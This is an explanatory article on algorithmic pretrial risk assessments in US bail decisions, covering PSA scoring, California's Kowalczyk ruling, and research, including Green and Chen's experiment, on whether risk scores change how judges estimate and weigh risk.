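# Algorithmic risk assessments in bail decisions and their effect on how judges reason

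## Bail decisions and the scores that judges are given

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge decides whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts the judge is given a risk assessment, which is a statistical estimate of how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge may follow or disregard it, because the law leaves the decision with the judge. Supporters usually argue that risk assessments improve judges' estimates of risk. The assessments might also change how much weight judges give to risk relative to liberty and the other aims of the law, which is harder to test.

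### What the judge decides, and on what papers

The mildest outcome is release on own recognizance (ROR), in which the defendant promises to return to court and no money is at stake. A judge can also attach conditions to release, such as regular check-ins, an ankle monitor or an order to stay away from a victim. Under money bail, the defendant is released only after someone posts a sum, which the court can keep if the defendant fails to appear. The judge can also order detention without the chance to post bail. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) sort judges' decisions in four Utah counties into ROR, low cash bail, high cash bail and remand, their term for detention without bail.

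Money bail can result in either release or detention. Under the same order, one defendant can go home that afternoon while a poorer one stays in jail for months. Imai and colleagues point out that even a defendant granted ROR may stay locked up because of another criminal case, an immigration hold or a psychiatric evaluation.

The Utah judges made the first bail decision shortly after the arrest and without a hearing, so they heard from neither the defendant nor a lawyer. Each judge logged into an online system and read the charges and a sworn statement, almost always by the arresting officer, that described the arrest in a paragraph or two. The judge could also search the person's criminal history. The judge had to decide at the same time, from the same papers, whether the police had probable cause for the arrest. Elsewhere, lawyers argue about bail at a live hearing, and a defendant can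 ask a court to reconsider the decision. But where judges have as little information as they did in Utah, a sheet with numerical scores and a recommendation may be a large part of what they know about the person.

### The aims that the law sets against each other

When judges decide whether to restrict a person awaiting trial, they weigh the need to make sure the person returns to court and to protect the public, including any victim, against the person's liberty and the presumption of innocence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an organisation that helps courts use risk assessments, quotes the US Supreme Court's statement that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial is the carefully limited exception. The same preference for liberty applies to milder restrictions. Fresno County, California, explains in its material on risk scores that a judge may impose conditions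 only if they are the least restrictive ones necessary.

States differ in how far judges may consider public safety in bail decisions, and the rules have changed over time. California's highest court held in 1973 that bail served only to bring the defendant back to court. Voters amended the state constitution in 1982 to allow detention in some cases of violence or threatened violence, and in 2008 they made the safety of the public and of victims the "primary considerations" in bail decisions. They did not repeal the older right to release on bail, which dates from 1849, so courts had to work out how the two provisions applied together.

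The case that settled the matter began in January 2021, when Gerald Kowalczyk, whom The Marshall Project (2026) describes as disabled and unhoused, tried to pay for a hamburger with six credit cards, three of which belonged to people who had lost them. Prosecutors in San Mateo County charged him with several felonies, including identity theft, and a judge set bail at $75,000. When Kowalczyk asked for release or a lower sum, the prosecutor wanted to keep bail at $75,000, but the judge denied it altogether, citing 64 prior convictions, most of them for misdemeanors, and a record of failing to comply with supervision. *The California Supreme Court puts on the record the best arguments*, a commentary by the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, reports that he spent six months in jail. He was released after pleading no contest to a single misdemeanor.

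On 30 April 2026 the California Supreme Court held unanimously in *In re Kowalczyk* that the trial judge had erred. Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) set out the questions that judges must now ask. The judge first asks whether the constitution permits detention. Outside capital cases, it permits detention of people charged with a violent felony or a felony sexual assault if clear and convincing evidence shows a substantial likelihood that release would lead to great bodily harm. It also permits detention of people charged with any felony who have threatened someone with great bodily harm, if there is a substantial likelihood that they would carry out the threat. Everyone else has a right to release. For them, the judge considers whether conditions that cost no money would protect the public and bring the person back to court. The judge may set money bail only if clear and convincing evidence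 shows that such conditions would not do so. The amount must generally be one that the defendant can reasonably attain, though it need not be convenient. Judges may no longer detain people by setting bail that they know to be out of reach.

District attorneys had warned the court that this reading would lead to the release of fentanyl dealers, felons caught with guns, and domestic abusers who stop just short of threats. Justice Groban, in a concurring opinion that two colleagues joined, answered that stay-away orders, searches, curfews and electronic monitoring can deal with most of these dangers. He accepted that some released defendants will flee or offend, but considered that risk unavoidable in any system that presumes innocence. He also said that people detained without a conviction lose jobs, homes and custody of their children, and that some plead guilty to offences they did not commit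 because a plea is the quickest way to get out of jail.

Neither justice mentions risk scores, but their reasoning shows when an estimate of risk can lawfully affect a bail decision. In California, a person charged with a nonviolent felony who has threatened nobody has a right to release regardless of their score. A risk estimate can help a judge choose release conditions, decide whether money bail is needed and, in the most serious cases, determine whether there is a "substantial likelihood" of great bodily harm. The court attached no percentage to that phrase. It also didn't say how many missed court dates would outweigh a month of someone's liberty. Judges make that tradeoff every day, although no court could reduce it to a formula.

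### How the Public Safety Assessment produces a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used American pretrial tool that estimates three risks from a person's age and eight criminal-history factors. It does not use race or place of residence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which funded the tool, says in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) that researchers drew the factors from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, but *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* puts the data set at 746,525 cases.

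Staff first look up each factor in court and police databases. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) restricts them to adult records of offences that can lead to jail or prison. They may not use anything the person says in an interview, so a job, a family or a good reason for a missed hearing has no effect on the result. A missed hearing counts even if the court later dismissed the case.

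Software then assigns points. According to one of the tool's developers, quoted by Stanford Law School (2019), the points come from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The regression gives each factor an odds ratio, the number by which the odds of, say, a missed court date are multiplied when the factor is present. The researchers rounded these ratios to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places. The scoring is simple enough to do by hand, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids this because people make mistakes.

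APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes the weight of every factor. In an invented example, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He is already awaiting trial in another case, has one misdemeanor conviction that brought no jail time, and missed one court date last year. A dash in the table means that the factor is not used in that score.

| Factor | Defendant | Points: missed court date | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
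|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offence and age 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
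| Missed court dates in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total** | | **4 of 7** | **7 of 13** | **2 of 7** |
| **Result for the judge** | | **4 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **5 on a scale of 1 to 6** | **No violence flag** |

A fixed conversion turns the totals into the results in the last row. Three or four points for missed court dates become a score of 4, and seven or eight points for new arrests become a score of 5. The violence flag appears at four or more points. The judge sees the three results separately because APPR does not allow courts to merge them into one number.

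Small facts can change the scores considerably. This man's new-arrest score would have been 4 instead of 5 if the police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, and 3 if he had not had a pending case. An open charge, though unproven, adds three points to the new-arrest total, more than a misdemeanor conviction and a felony conviction combined. That weight may well be right for prediction, but it is harder to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. A judge who sees only the 5 cannot tell that an open charge raised it, although the full printout lists the inputs.

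In the last step, a decision-making framework (DMF) turns the scores into a recommendation. The DMF, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* now calls a Release Conditions Matrix, is a table that matches scores to recommendations on release, bail and monitoring. The scores follow the same rules everywhere, but each jurisdiction sets its own table. One county could recommend ROR with a monthly check-in for a man with scores of 4 and 5, while its neighbour recommends cash bail, even if both agree on how risky he is. Imai and colleagues describe the DMF as the place where local circumstances and values come in. A judge who reads "cash bail recommended" is therefore seeing the result of someone else's first attempt to weigh risk against liberty.

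The scores are also designed to estimate only what will happen if a defendant goes free without any intervention. Imai and colleagues object that they do not estimate how much bail or monitoring would change that outcome. The scores therefore cannot distinguish a defendant who would return to court because of a check-in from one who would stay away regardless. A California judge has to make this distinction before turning to money bail.

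### How accurate the scores are and how many courts use them

Most pretrial tools in use resemble the PSA in being short point scales that don't use modern machine learning. Studies usually report their accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen released person who missed court or had a new arrest than to a randomly chosen one who did neither, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, lists the customary labels: 0.64 to 0.70 is "good" and 0.71 or higher is "excellent".

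Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six tools and found that validity was typically good to excellent, which on the customary bands means an AUC of 0.64 or more. These labels are generous. Given one defendant who goes on to have the predicted outcome, such as a new arrest, and one who does not, a tool with an AUC of 0.71, the bottom of the "excellent" band, still ranks them in the wrong order about 29 times in 100. That is a real improvement on chance, but it leaves many cases in which a judge could be right to override the tool. The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people, not how many defendants with a particular score, such as 5, go on to a new arrest.

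Counts of how many courts use such tools are old. APPR's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) relies on a 2019 survey, in which close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used a pretrial tool. Nearly half of those jurisdictions had adopted theirs within the previous five years, and 14 states passed legislation on the subject in 2017 alone. Imai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that dozens of jurisdictions across the country provide the PSA to judges.

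### The case for the scores, and what a simulation cannot settle

The best-known argument for prediction in bail decisions comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). They trained a machine-learning algorithm on past cases in New York City and simulated what would have happened if it, rather than the judges, had decided whom to jail. The algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

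The gains were so large because the judges' choices tracked risk poorly. Judges released 48.5% of the group that the algorithm ranked as riskiest. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from across the ranking, not just from the top. If they had chosen by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with 48.2% as many additional detainees. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York City judges with different methods and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

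Any such comparison faces the problem of selective labels, in which researchers can observe misconduct on release only among people whom a judge released. Suppose that judges jail 300 of 1,000 defendants, and that an algorithm would also jail 300, but would jail 120 whom the judges released and release 120 whom the judges jailed. Researchers have records of how the first 120 behaved on release, but no such records for the second 120, because they were in jail. Any claim that the algorithm could release more people without increasing misconduct depends on how this second group would have behaved.

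D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, sets out how much uncertainty this leaves, drawing on a statistical framework by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues. Count each release that ends in misconduct as a cost of 1, and each needless detention as a cost of *ℓ*. In the simplest case, the gap between the best and the worst possible verdict on the algorithm, compared with the judges, is

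(1 + *ℓ*) × the share of all defendants whom the judges jailed and the algorithm would release.

If one of these people would have misbehaved, the algorithm makes an error that the judge avoided, with a loss of 1. Otherwise, the judge made an error that the algorithm avoids, with a loss of *ℓ*. With 120 such people in 1,000 and *ℓ* set at 1, the gap is 0.24 per defendant, which can easily be wider than the difference a researcher hopes to measure.

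Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed the selective labels problem, the lack of data on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, by using the way courts assign cases. If courts assign cases at random, lenient and strict judges face similar defendants, so the people whom only the lenient judges release show how some of the strict judges' detainees would have behaved. This comparison does not help with defendants whom every judge would jail, so the researchers calculated bounds for them, including a worst case in which every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. The finding that judges often misjudge risk does not depend on the exact percentages.

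But the simulation replaces the judge, which no advisory tool does. D'Amour explains that a researcher can run an algorithm on old cases to see what it would have chosen, but can't do the same with an advised judge, because the file records only one decision, made either with the score or without it. An advised judge might follow the score where it is wrong and override it where it is right, or might accept the estimate but give more weight to a family that depends on the defendant's wages. The 24.7% and 41.9% figures therefore apply to an algorithm that decides every case and is more elaborate than the point scales most judges receive. To find out what judges do with a score, researchers have to give it to people who make the decision themselves and compare them with people who decide without it.

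## Two ways a score can change a decision

Such a comparison can show that a score changed people's decisions, but not how. A judge who jails more people after a county adopts a risk assessment may now think those defendants are riskier. Or the judge may think they are as risky as before but be less willing to accept the risk. Supporters of the tool could defend the first change as the result of better information, but the second is a change in bail policy that no legislature voted for.

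### Estimating risk and weighing it

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, divide a decision into two steps. In the risk-prediction process, a person uses the facts about a defendant to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. This estimate is the perceived risk. In the decision-making process, the person weighs perceived risk against everything else that matters, such as the harm jail would do, and decides.

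Perceived risk can differ from the printed score. A judge who sees a high score but learns that the defendant missed a hearing because he was in hospital may still think the risk is low, and the judge uses that estimate, rather than the score, in the second step.

Green and Chen describe four scenarios, depending on whether a score changes the estimate, the weighing, both or neither. In scenario 1, the baseline, people decide without a score. In scenario 2 the score changes only the weighing, which Green and Chen rule out because earlier studies had shown that seeing a score changes people's estimates. Advocates of risk assessments usually assume scenario 3, in which the score changes only the estimate, so better predictions lead directly to better-informed decisions. In scenario 4 the score changes both, and more accurate predictions may not improve decisions. Green and Chen regard a systematic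 change in the weighing as a change in public policy, because officials put a law into practice by balancing its aims in individual cases.

The two steps come from the way policy documents and court rulings describe risk assessments. A judge with a few minutes for each case may never form a separate estimate of risk, let alone a percentage. But the official argument for the tools depends on separating the two steps, so it is fair to test the argument on that basis.

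### A threshold for detention

The simplest rule for the second step compares two costs. Let *p* be perceived risk, *M* the cost of misconduct and *D* the cost of detention, with both costs measured as the judge feels them. Releasing a defendant costs *M* if misconduct follows and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Detention costs *D* regardless of what the defendant would have done. The judge therefore detains when

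*p* × *M* > *D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D* / *M*.

If a judge rates the harm of misconduct at 100 and the harm of detention at 40, the threshold for detention is 40%. Suppose the judge, working from the police statement alone, puts a defendant's risk at 45% and sends him to jail. If a score lowers that estimate to 35%, the judge should release him. But if seeing the score also makes misconduct feel worse, so that the judge rates its harm at 130, the threshold falls to 40/130, or about 31%. The defendant then stays in jail, although the judge thinks he is less risky than before. The table applies the same numbers to all four scenarios, with the harm of detention fixed at 40.

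| Scenario | Perceived risk | Felt cost of misconduct | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No score | 45% | 100 | 40% | Jail |
| 2. Score changes only the weighing | 45% | 130 | 31% | Jail |
| 3. Score changes only the estimate | 35% | 100 | 40% | Release |
| 4. Score changes both | 35% | 130 | 31% | Jail |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If the judge had come to care less about liberty, and rated the harm of detention at 31 instead of 40 while still rating the harm of misconduct at 100, the threshold would also have been 31%.

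Money bail complicates the rule because the judge may not know whether the defendant can pay. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright (2025) therefore multiplies the cost of detention by the chance that bail will lead to it. If that chance is one half, the expected cost of setting bail is 20 and the threshold falls to 20%. A judge who would not order a defendant's detention outright might therefore still set a bail that keeps him in jail.

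### Why decisions alone cannot separate the two effects

In scenario 4, the score has two large effects that cancel each other out. The defendant goes to jail with or without the score, so a researcher who knows only what the judge decided would see no effect.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This could happen if judges ignore the scores, or if the scores change both how judges estimate risk and how they weigh it, with opposite effects on their decisions.

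When a decision does change, a researcher also cannot tell from the decision alone whether the judge's perception of risk or the threshold for detention changed. If a judge jails someone he would otherwise have released, perceived risk may have risen from 35% to 45% while the threshold stayed at 40%, or perceived risk may have stayed at 35% while the threshold fell to 31%. Collecting more cases does not help, because even a precisely measured detention rate depends on both the estimates and the threshold.

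To separate the two effects, researchers need to know perceived risk, which courts do not record. Asking decision-makers to estimate the probability of misconduct before they decide would make them think about risk, whether or not they had seen a score. Green and Chen avoided this by asking some participants to estimate risk and others to decide. Albright instead used a change in Kentucky law that gave judges a new recommendation based on risk levels they already had.

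A good measure of perceived risk can still mislead researchers if it combines different kinds of misconduct. Suppose a judge sees the PSA's violence flag and still estimates a 35% chance of misconduct, but now thinks the likely misconduct is an assault rather than a missed hearing. Misconduct seems more serious to the judge because the judge has learned something relevant about the defendant. A researcher who recorded only the 35% would mistake this new information for a change in how the judge weighs risk.

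A score can also change how judges weigh risk in a way that a single threshold does not capture. Green and Chen distinguish greater risk aversion, which makes detention more likely at every level of perceived risk, from greater sensitivity to risk, which makes each increase in perceived risk matter more. If a score made judges more sensitive to risk, they might detain fewer people at 20% risk and more at 60%, and the total might barely change. Judges could become more sensitive if they stopped paying attention to other facts, such as a sick child at home, that had previously led them to release some high-risk defendants.

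### Influences on the estimate

Some of the best-known worries about computer advice mainly concern the first step. One is anchoring, people's tendency to settle on an estimate close to a number they have just seen, even when it deserves little weight. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman popularized the idea in the 1970s. A judge who anchors on a score will adjust too little for facts that the score leaves out. This mistake would still fit scenario 3, because two judges with the same perceived risk would decide alike, whether or not they had seen the score. Anchoring would affect the decision more directly if the sheet also suggested a bail amount, since the judge might then set a similar amount.

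*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite tendencies in how people respond to algorithmic tools. Automation bias leads people to follow a tool even when available information shows it is wrong. A judge might overlook a threat described in the police statement because no violence flag appeared, or set high bail because of a score inflated by an obvious clerical error. Algorithm aversion leads people to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when evidence shows it predicts better than they do. A judge who releases someone with a low score and later reads about that person's arrest might stop trusting low scores.

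It is hard to say whether automation bias or algorithm aversion should be stronger in bail decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where someone could in principle know the right answer at the time. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of human behaviour, in which every forecaster makes many mistakes. Bail decisions also rely on such forecasts, which suggests that aversion should be the greater danger. But complex tasks and time pressure encourage automation bias, and bail judges often work quickly.

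Their own evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show incorrect risk scores in some cases. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Unlike the Utah bail judges, the staff had often spoken to someone who knew about the case, which gave them a better chance of spotting the mistakes.

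De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn against treating every departure from a tool as a sign of distrust. A worker may believe the score and still think something else matters more. A court's override rate is ambiguous for the same reason, since it includes both cases in which judges disagreed with the estimate and cases in which they accepted it but gave other factors more weight.

### Attention to risk and fear of loss

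Green and Chen expect scores to change how judges weigh risk mainly because of salience, the degree to which something stands out and draws attention. A PSA report covers the risks of releasing a defendant but has no number for the chance that the defendant will lose a job or a home while in jail. More than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations have warned that this emphasis on risk will prompt judges to treat defendants more harshly.

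Research on priming, in which an earlier cue affects a later choice, gives some support to the idea. Green and Chen cite experiments in which people, including financial professionals, became less willing to make or support risky decisions after being led to think about risk. If a risk score works the same way, even a low score should make judges more cautious at a given level of perceived risk. A sheet that reminded them to consider misconduct, without giving a number, should have some of the same effect.

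Loss framing, a related explanation, concerns how the sheet describes the outcome. People, including judges, try harder to avoid an outcome when someone presents it as a loss. A 30% chance that a defendant will miss court is also a 70% chance that he will attend. A judge who cared only about the probability would treat the two descriptions alike, but loss framing predicts more detentions when the sheet gives the chance of missing court. Salience could still increase detention when the sheet gives the chance of attending, because both descriptions direct attention to court attendance rather than to the defendant's job or family.

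### Blame and the cover that a recommendation gives

Judges may also change their decisions because a recommendation changes who gets the blame. In Albright's model, judges worry only about damage to their reputations. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a person the judge jailed would have behaved well. This already gives judges a reason to be harsh, which a recommendation can weaken or strengthen.

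A judge who follows a recommendation to release can later point to the legislature or agency that set it. Albright notes that after recent attempts at bail reform, judges in New York City routinely said they had released people only because the law forced them to. A judge who ignores a recommendation of harsh bail is more exposed to criticism than if there had been no recommendation. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over a low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

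In the simple rule, this changes how bad misconduct would feel to the judge. If a recommendation to release lowers that value from 100 to 80, the threshold for detention rises from 40% to 50%. If a recommendation to detain raises it to 130, the threshold falls to 31%. The judge would then release a defendant with a perceived risk of 45% under the first recommendation but detain the same defendant under the second.

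McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) develop a more general version of the argument in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a person feels an extra loss when a mistake goes against advice. Detention counts as a loss only if the defendant would have behaved well, so the threshold without a recommendation is *D* / (*D* + *M*), or 40/140, about 29%. If the extra loss is 30, a recommendation to jail raises the loss from a mistaken release from 100 to 130 and lowers the threshold to 40/170, about 24%. A recommendation to release raises the loss from a mistaken detention from 40 to 70 and raises the threshold to 70/170, about 41%.

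A bad result may be worse for a judge who departed from the recommendation, because it could lead to an audit or public criticism. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive this effect from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point, a bad result after departing from it feels like a loss. On this account, judges with no voters or supervisors to fear could still give a recommendation too much weight.

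McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as these extra penalties grow, people follow recommendations more and make less use of what they alone know, so their decisions become worse on average. The distortion disappears when a person is certain of the right decision, but it can be large when either choice might easily be wrong, as is common in bail cases. In some settings, giving no recommendation is better than giving any. But this result assumes that the judge and the tool's designer would otherwise agree on how bad each mistake is. A legislature that thinks its judges are too harsh might introduce a lenient recommendation because it would shield them from blame for releasing defendants.

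In Albright's model, a lenient recommendation affects decisions by making a mistaken release less bad for the judge, while in McLaughlin and Spiess's model it does so by making a mistaken detention worse. A judge who worries only about blame would probably be little affected by the second change, since nobody can identify the mistaken detentions, but loss aversion could still make the judge feel it.

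Unlike anchoring and salience, the blame explanation also predicts that changing the recommendation should change decisions even if the score stays the same. In Albright's model, a recommendation that only conveyed information would have no effect on judges who already knew the risk level, but one that shielded them from blame would make them more lenient. The Kentucky results fit the second case. McLaughlin and Spiess add that people may read a high score as an implied recommendation, so blame could matter even where a court provides only scores.

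Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. Fear of blame explains this pattern better than automation bias does, because De-Arteaga and colleagues report that social accountability reduces automation bias. However, judges might also become harsher towards high-risk defendants before an election without any recommendation.

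### Where risk is the only lawful ground

One objection to Green and Chen's concern is that the law may require judges to focus on risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where bail judges may consider facts about a case or defendant only if they are relevant to the risk of misconduct. Judges there may not, for example, base the decision on a defendant's refusal to admit guilt. If a score makes them weigh risk more and irrelevant facts less, it brings their decisions closer to what the law requires. In sentencing, however, judges may pursue several aims, and a tool that predicts only reoffending could distract them from the others.

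The objection answers complaints about greater sensitivity to risk well, but it is weaker when a score lowers the threshold for detention. A judge who considers only risk must still decide how much risk is too much. Angelova and colleagues give each judge in their model a release threshold, which they interpret as how the judge weighs misconduct against the social benefit of release. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise describe choosing a risk threshold as a normative matter that data cannot settle. If a score lowered a judge's threshold from 40% to 31%, the judge would detain defendants whose risk fell between those levels, even though neither their risk nor the law had changed.

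The objection also depends on the jurisdiction. In California, where many defendants have a right to release regardless of their score, a judge who gave risk more weight because of a score could impose restrictions that the law does not allow.

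## The Green and Chen experiment

Courts do not record how risky judges think a defendant is, so Green and Chen collected estimates of risk themselves. In May 2020 they ran an online experiment with 2,140 lay people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for short tasks. About half of the participants dealt with bail, and the rest dealt with government loans for home improvements. Green and Chen concluded that in both settings a risk score changed how people weighed risk as well as how they estimated it. The experiment gives good evidence that better estimates need not lead to better decisions. The evidence that people weighed risk differently is weaker, because it depends on an assumption about what the participants who made decisions believed.

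### The participants and their tasks

Green and Chen used the loans as a second setting with a similar conflict of aims. A loan official weighs the risk of default against the aim of helping low-income people who cannot get affordable bank loans. They knew of no government that used risk scores for such loans, although governments do use them to allocate other kinds of help.

Green and Chen built a score for each setting with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The bail score came from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom judges in large urban counties had released between 1990 and 2009. It used age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier missed court date to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. The loan score came from 45,218 home-improvement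 loans made through Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. The AUC was 0.67 for bail and 0.69 for loans, similar to the AUCs of tools in use. Participants saw the score as a percentage, in steps of ten points, with no recommendation.

For each setting, Green and Chen chose 300 real cases and turned them into short profiles. A bail profile gave the five facts behind the score plus the defendant's race and gender. Of the 300 defendants, 189 were Black and 111 were white. All had been released before trial, so the researchers knew how many had missed court or been arrested again (36.0%). Among the loan applicants, 15.3% had defaulted.

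In each setting, Green and Chen showed the score to half of the participants and split both halves by task. A quarter of the participants, the predictors, estimated the risk for 40 profiles on a scale from 0% to 100%. The other three-quarters, the deciders, made a yes-or-no choice about each of 30 profiles. In the bail setting, they could release or detain a defendant but could not set money bail or release conditions. Everyone learned from a tutorial which considerations mattered, including aims other than reducing risk. Those who would see the score also learned how accurate it was and could use it as they wished.

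Everyone received $3, and predictors could earn up to $1 more for accuracy. Their bonus depended on the Brier score, which penalises a prediction by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting misconduct as 1 and good conduct as 0. Someone who gives a 40% risk for a defendant who then misses court is off by 0.6, so the penalty is 0.36. People can expect to earn the most by reporting the risk they believe is correct.

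Green and Chen inferred the deciders' perceived risk from the predictors' estimates, because asking deciders directly might have prompted them to think about risk. For each profile and condition, they averaged the estimates of about 18 predictors and assigned that average to every decider who saw the same profile under the same condition. If predictors put a defendant at 45% on average without the score and 35% with it, the analysis assigns 45% to every decider who judged him without the score and 35% to every decider who judged him with it.

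### Better estimates, but not always better decisions

Green and Chen measured the quality of a prediction as 1 minus its squared error, so a perfect prediction gets 1. The bail score raised average quality from 0.72 to 0.75, and the loan score raised it from 0.75 to 0.83, but both started low. Answering 50% for every defendant would have averaged 0.75, about the same as predictors with the bail score, because each answer would have been off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Answering 20% for every loan applicant would have averaged about 0.87, which is better than predictors did even with the loan score.

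With the score, average perceived risk fell slightly in the bail setting, from 40.6% to 38.9%. It fell much further in the loan setting, from 38.5% to 24.3%, because people without the score had greatly overestimated how often borrowers default. The bail score also changed how predictors weighed the facts. Those without it rated a defendant who had missed court before about 28 points riskier than an otherwise similar defendant who had not, while those with it saw a difference of about 20 points. Only those without the score treated a violent charge as a sign of higher risk than a drug charge.

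Participants who saw the bail score detained 42.1% of defendants, while those who did not see it detained 44.5%. The share of "accurate" decisions was 58.4% with the score and 56.7% without it. A decision counts as accurate if the participant detained someone who went on to miss court or be arrested, or released someone who did neither. By this measure, releasing all 300 defendants would have been accurate 64% of the time. Green and Chen put the word in quotation marks because a participant who releases a risky defendant for the sake of liberty has not necessarily made a mistake.

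In the loan task, although perceived risk fell by 14 percentage points, deciders refused 23.1% of applicants with the score and 22.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of accurate decisions fell slightly with the score, from 72.2% to 70.5%, even though people who estimated risk did much better with it.

Green and Chen also compared changes in perceived risk with changes in decisions for each profile. The score lowered perceived risk for 54.0% of defendants, but only 59.3% of those defendants had a lower detention rate with the score. For loans, perceived risk fell for 92.3% of applicants, but only 52.0% of those applicants had a lower refusal rate. Green and Chen take this as a sign that something besides perceived risk had changed.

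This comparison is weaker for bail than it looks. An average of 18 estimates has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 7 points. The average change in perceived risk was less than 2 points. Many of the measured changes must therefore be noise, which would weaken the link between perceived risk and detention even if participants weighed risk as before. In the loan setting, the change in perceived risk was too large for noise to explain.

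### Detention and refusal at the same perceived risk

The main test compares decisions made with and without the score at the same level of perceived risk. If the score changes only people's risk estimates, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% should be equally likely to be detained in both cases. Green and Chen checked this with a logistic regression, which relates perceived risk to the odds of detention. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance corresponds to odds of 3.

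With *R* as perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, the results for bail were:

Without the score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60 × *R*

With the score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87 × *R*

At a perceived risk of 30%, *R* is 3. Without the score, the log odds are −2.74 + 1.80 = −0.94. Raising *e*, about 2.718, to that power gives odds of 0.39, or a 28% chance of detention. With the score, the log odds are −3.88 + 2.61 = −1.27, which gives odds of 0.28, or a 22% chance.

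For loans, the intercept moved from −4.15 to −3.41 and the slope from 0.60 to 0.65. The table uses the same calculation for both settings. Green and Chen used unrounded coefficients, and their figures differ from those in the table by less than one percentage point. The regression accounts for differences between participants and between profiles, so the chances describe a typical participant and a typical profile.

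| Setting | Perceived risk | Odds without score | Odds with score | Chance without score | Chance with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail: detention | 30% | 0.39 | 0.28 | 28% | 22% |
| Bail: detention | 60% | 2.36 | 3.82 | 70% | 79% |
| Loans: refusal | 30% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 9% | 19% |
| Loans: refusal | 60% | 0.58 | 1.63 | 37% | 62% |

In the bail setting, each extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 among participants who did not see the score and by 2.39 among those who did. Participants who saw the score were more lenient than the others when perceived risk was below about 42%, and harsher when it was above that level. Green and Chen distinguish this greater sensitivity to risk from risk aversion.

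In the loan setting, deciders became more risk-averse. The slope hardly changed, but deciders with the score were more than twice as likely as those without it to refuse an applicant at every perceived risk up to 46%, a range that covers 97.3% of the estimates made with the score. Green and Chen do not know why the settings differed. They suggest that people already think a lot about risk in bail cases, so the score only strengthened the habit, while in loan cases it drew attention to a concern that had been weaker.

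### A wider racial gap with fewer people in jail

No participant combined the better estimates with the old way of weighing risk, so Green and Chen used simulations to estimate what better prediction alone would have achieved. They fitted one set of models to participants' predictions and another to their decisions, each with and without the score, and applied them in every combination to more than 4,000 further defendants and a similar number of loan applicants.

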